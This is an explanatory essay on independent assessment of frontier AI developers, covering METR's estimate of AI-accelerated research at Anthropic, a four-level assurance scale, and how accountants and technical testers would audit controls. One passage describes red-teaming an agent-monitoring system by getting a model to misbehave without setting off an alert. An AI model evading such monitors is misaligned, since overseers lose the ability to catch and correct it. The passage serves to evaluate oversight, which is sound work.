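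An assessor that funds its own work still needs the developer's permission to carry it out. METR, for example, can refuse a developer's money but still depends on the developer for access to models, logs and interviews.

### METR's own yardstick

METR's work at Anthropic in November 2026 is the clearest case for letting an assessor choose its criteria. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks. It found that they were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Boise State Public Radio reported that the finding prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own.

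METR also reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report and concluded that the company had understated this acceleration. A compliance review would probably not have reached that conclusion, because Anthropic's management decides when the company has crossed its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR compared the current rate of progress with an earlier one, so Anthropic could not change the result by rewording its policy. Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, but there is no public evidence that the estimate prompted that decision.

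Criteria set by the assessor have drawbacks too. METR chose both the baseline period and the tasks, and different choices might have produced a different multiple. Nobody has published a comparable figure for OpenAI or Google, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic is unusual. Readers who distrust METR also have no agreed standard for judging its method.

Redaction makes the problem worse. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, since an account of what makes AI research faster also shows others how to do it. But readers then have to trust METR's reading of material they can't see. Accountants don't publish their working papers either, but they answer to peer reviewers and state licensing boards, and METR doesn't. METR did tell readers that the missing evidence was the most important,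 while PwC gave readers no such guidance about Facebook's blacked-out test tables. Another assessor with the same access could check METR's reading without publishing anything secret.

### Levels of confidence

A scale published in 2026 describes how much assurance such assessments can support. Its four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, apply to audits of frontier developers' safety and security claims.

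An AAL-1 audit examines particular systems for a limited time and relies partly on what the company provides. At AAL-2, auditors get more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the organisation. The two highest levels are longer-term goals that require closer and more continuous verification. At AAL-4, an auditor could be confident of the findings even if the company was trying to deceive it, but nobody yet knows how to achieve this reliably for a frontier developer.

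On this scale, Apollo's pilot is probably closest to AAL-1. It lasts four months, covers agreed claims and models, and lets OpenAI withhold some information. Anthropic has promised employee-level access, which would allow something closer to AAL-2 if evaluators get it.

The levels rank the evidence behind a finding but not the benchmark, which has to come from somewhere else. The earlier pathogen example shows the difference, with one developer setting a strict limit on uplift and the other a lenient one.

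| | Developer A, limit 1.1 | Developer B, limit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 audit | Some evidence that A meets a strict limit | Some evidence that B meets a lenient limit |
| AAL-4 audit | Near certainty that A meets a strict limit | Near certainty that B meets a lenient limit |

B could advertise a higher assurance level than A and still sell the more dangerous model. A customer who saw only "AAL-4" might assume B's model was safer. Reasonable and limited assurance already cause the same confusion, but a numbered scale makes it more likely because people tend to rank by number. A published level would be much safer if it appeared beside a statement of the limit the auditor tested.

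### Technical testers and accountants

A company can now hire either AI specialists, who have few settled standards, or accountants, who have detailed standards but little experience with frontier models. To see the difference, suppose both examine the same control, a monitor that reads every action a developer's AI agents take inside the company and alerts staff to suspicious ones.

An accounting firm would check that the monitor ran every day, that nobody could turn it off without permission, and that staff dealt with a sample of alerts on time. A specialist would try to get a model to misbehave without setting off an alert. If 30 of 100 attempts succeeded, the developer would learn that the monitor misses some misbehavior, which a year of perfectly handled alerts could not reveal. But a specialist working for a few weeks on a test copy could miss that staff had disconnected the real monitor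 from one platform, as happened with Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers. Auditors are more used to the routine work of checking every platform.

The accountants' best argument is that their rules limit what clients can persuade them to do. They must refuse criteria that are too vague, keep records that another accountant can follow, and state the limits of their opinion in a standard form. The template SOC 2 reports show that having these rules doesn't ensure that accountants follow them. If a developer meets its own clear but weak standards, even a diligent accountant would give it a clean opinion, which many readers would take for a finding of safety.

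Specialists are better placed to find problems that no control covers, and METR and Apollo have so far been unusually candid about the limits of their reports. But each assessor negotiates its own terms, and Mother Jones objects that OpenAI gives its assessors very different amounts of time and access. Because the terms differ, a reader can't compare the four reports with one another, let alone with reports on Google or Meta. If the assessors find little, it may be hard to tell whether the model is safe or the scope was narrow.

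Both groups have a commercial interest in this work. Accenture must win clients to recover a billion-dollar investment, and accounting firms would like AI assurance to become as routine as SOC 2. Apollo offers a monitoring product, Watcher, and Goodfire offers the platform its staff will use at OpenAI. Developers also have an interest, since an assessment is less likely to embarrass them if they negotiated its terms. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control the oversight.

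For now, the specialists' work is probably more useful than an accountant's for understanding the risk from these models, because an accountant needs criteria and the companies have not yet written the standards they promised for January. How much an accountant can add depends on what those standards contain. A standard that "the company monitors its AI agents" would let an auditor report that the monitor was running. If the standard instead required the monitor to catch at least 90% of planted attempts on every platform where agents work, the specialist would have a target to test and the accountant would have a criterion to accept. Management would still choose the 90%, but readers could see the number and compare it with other companies' thresholds.
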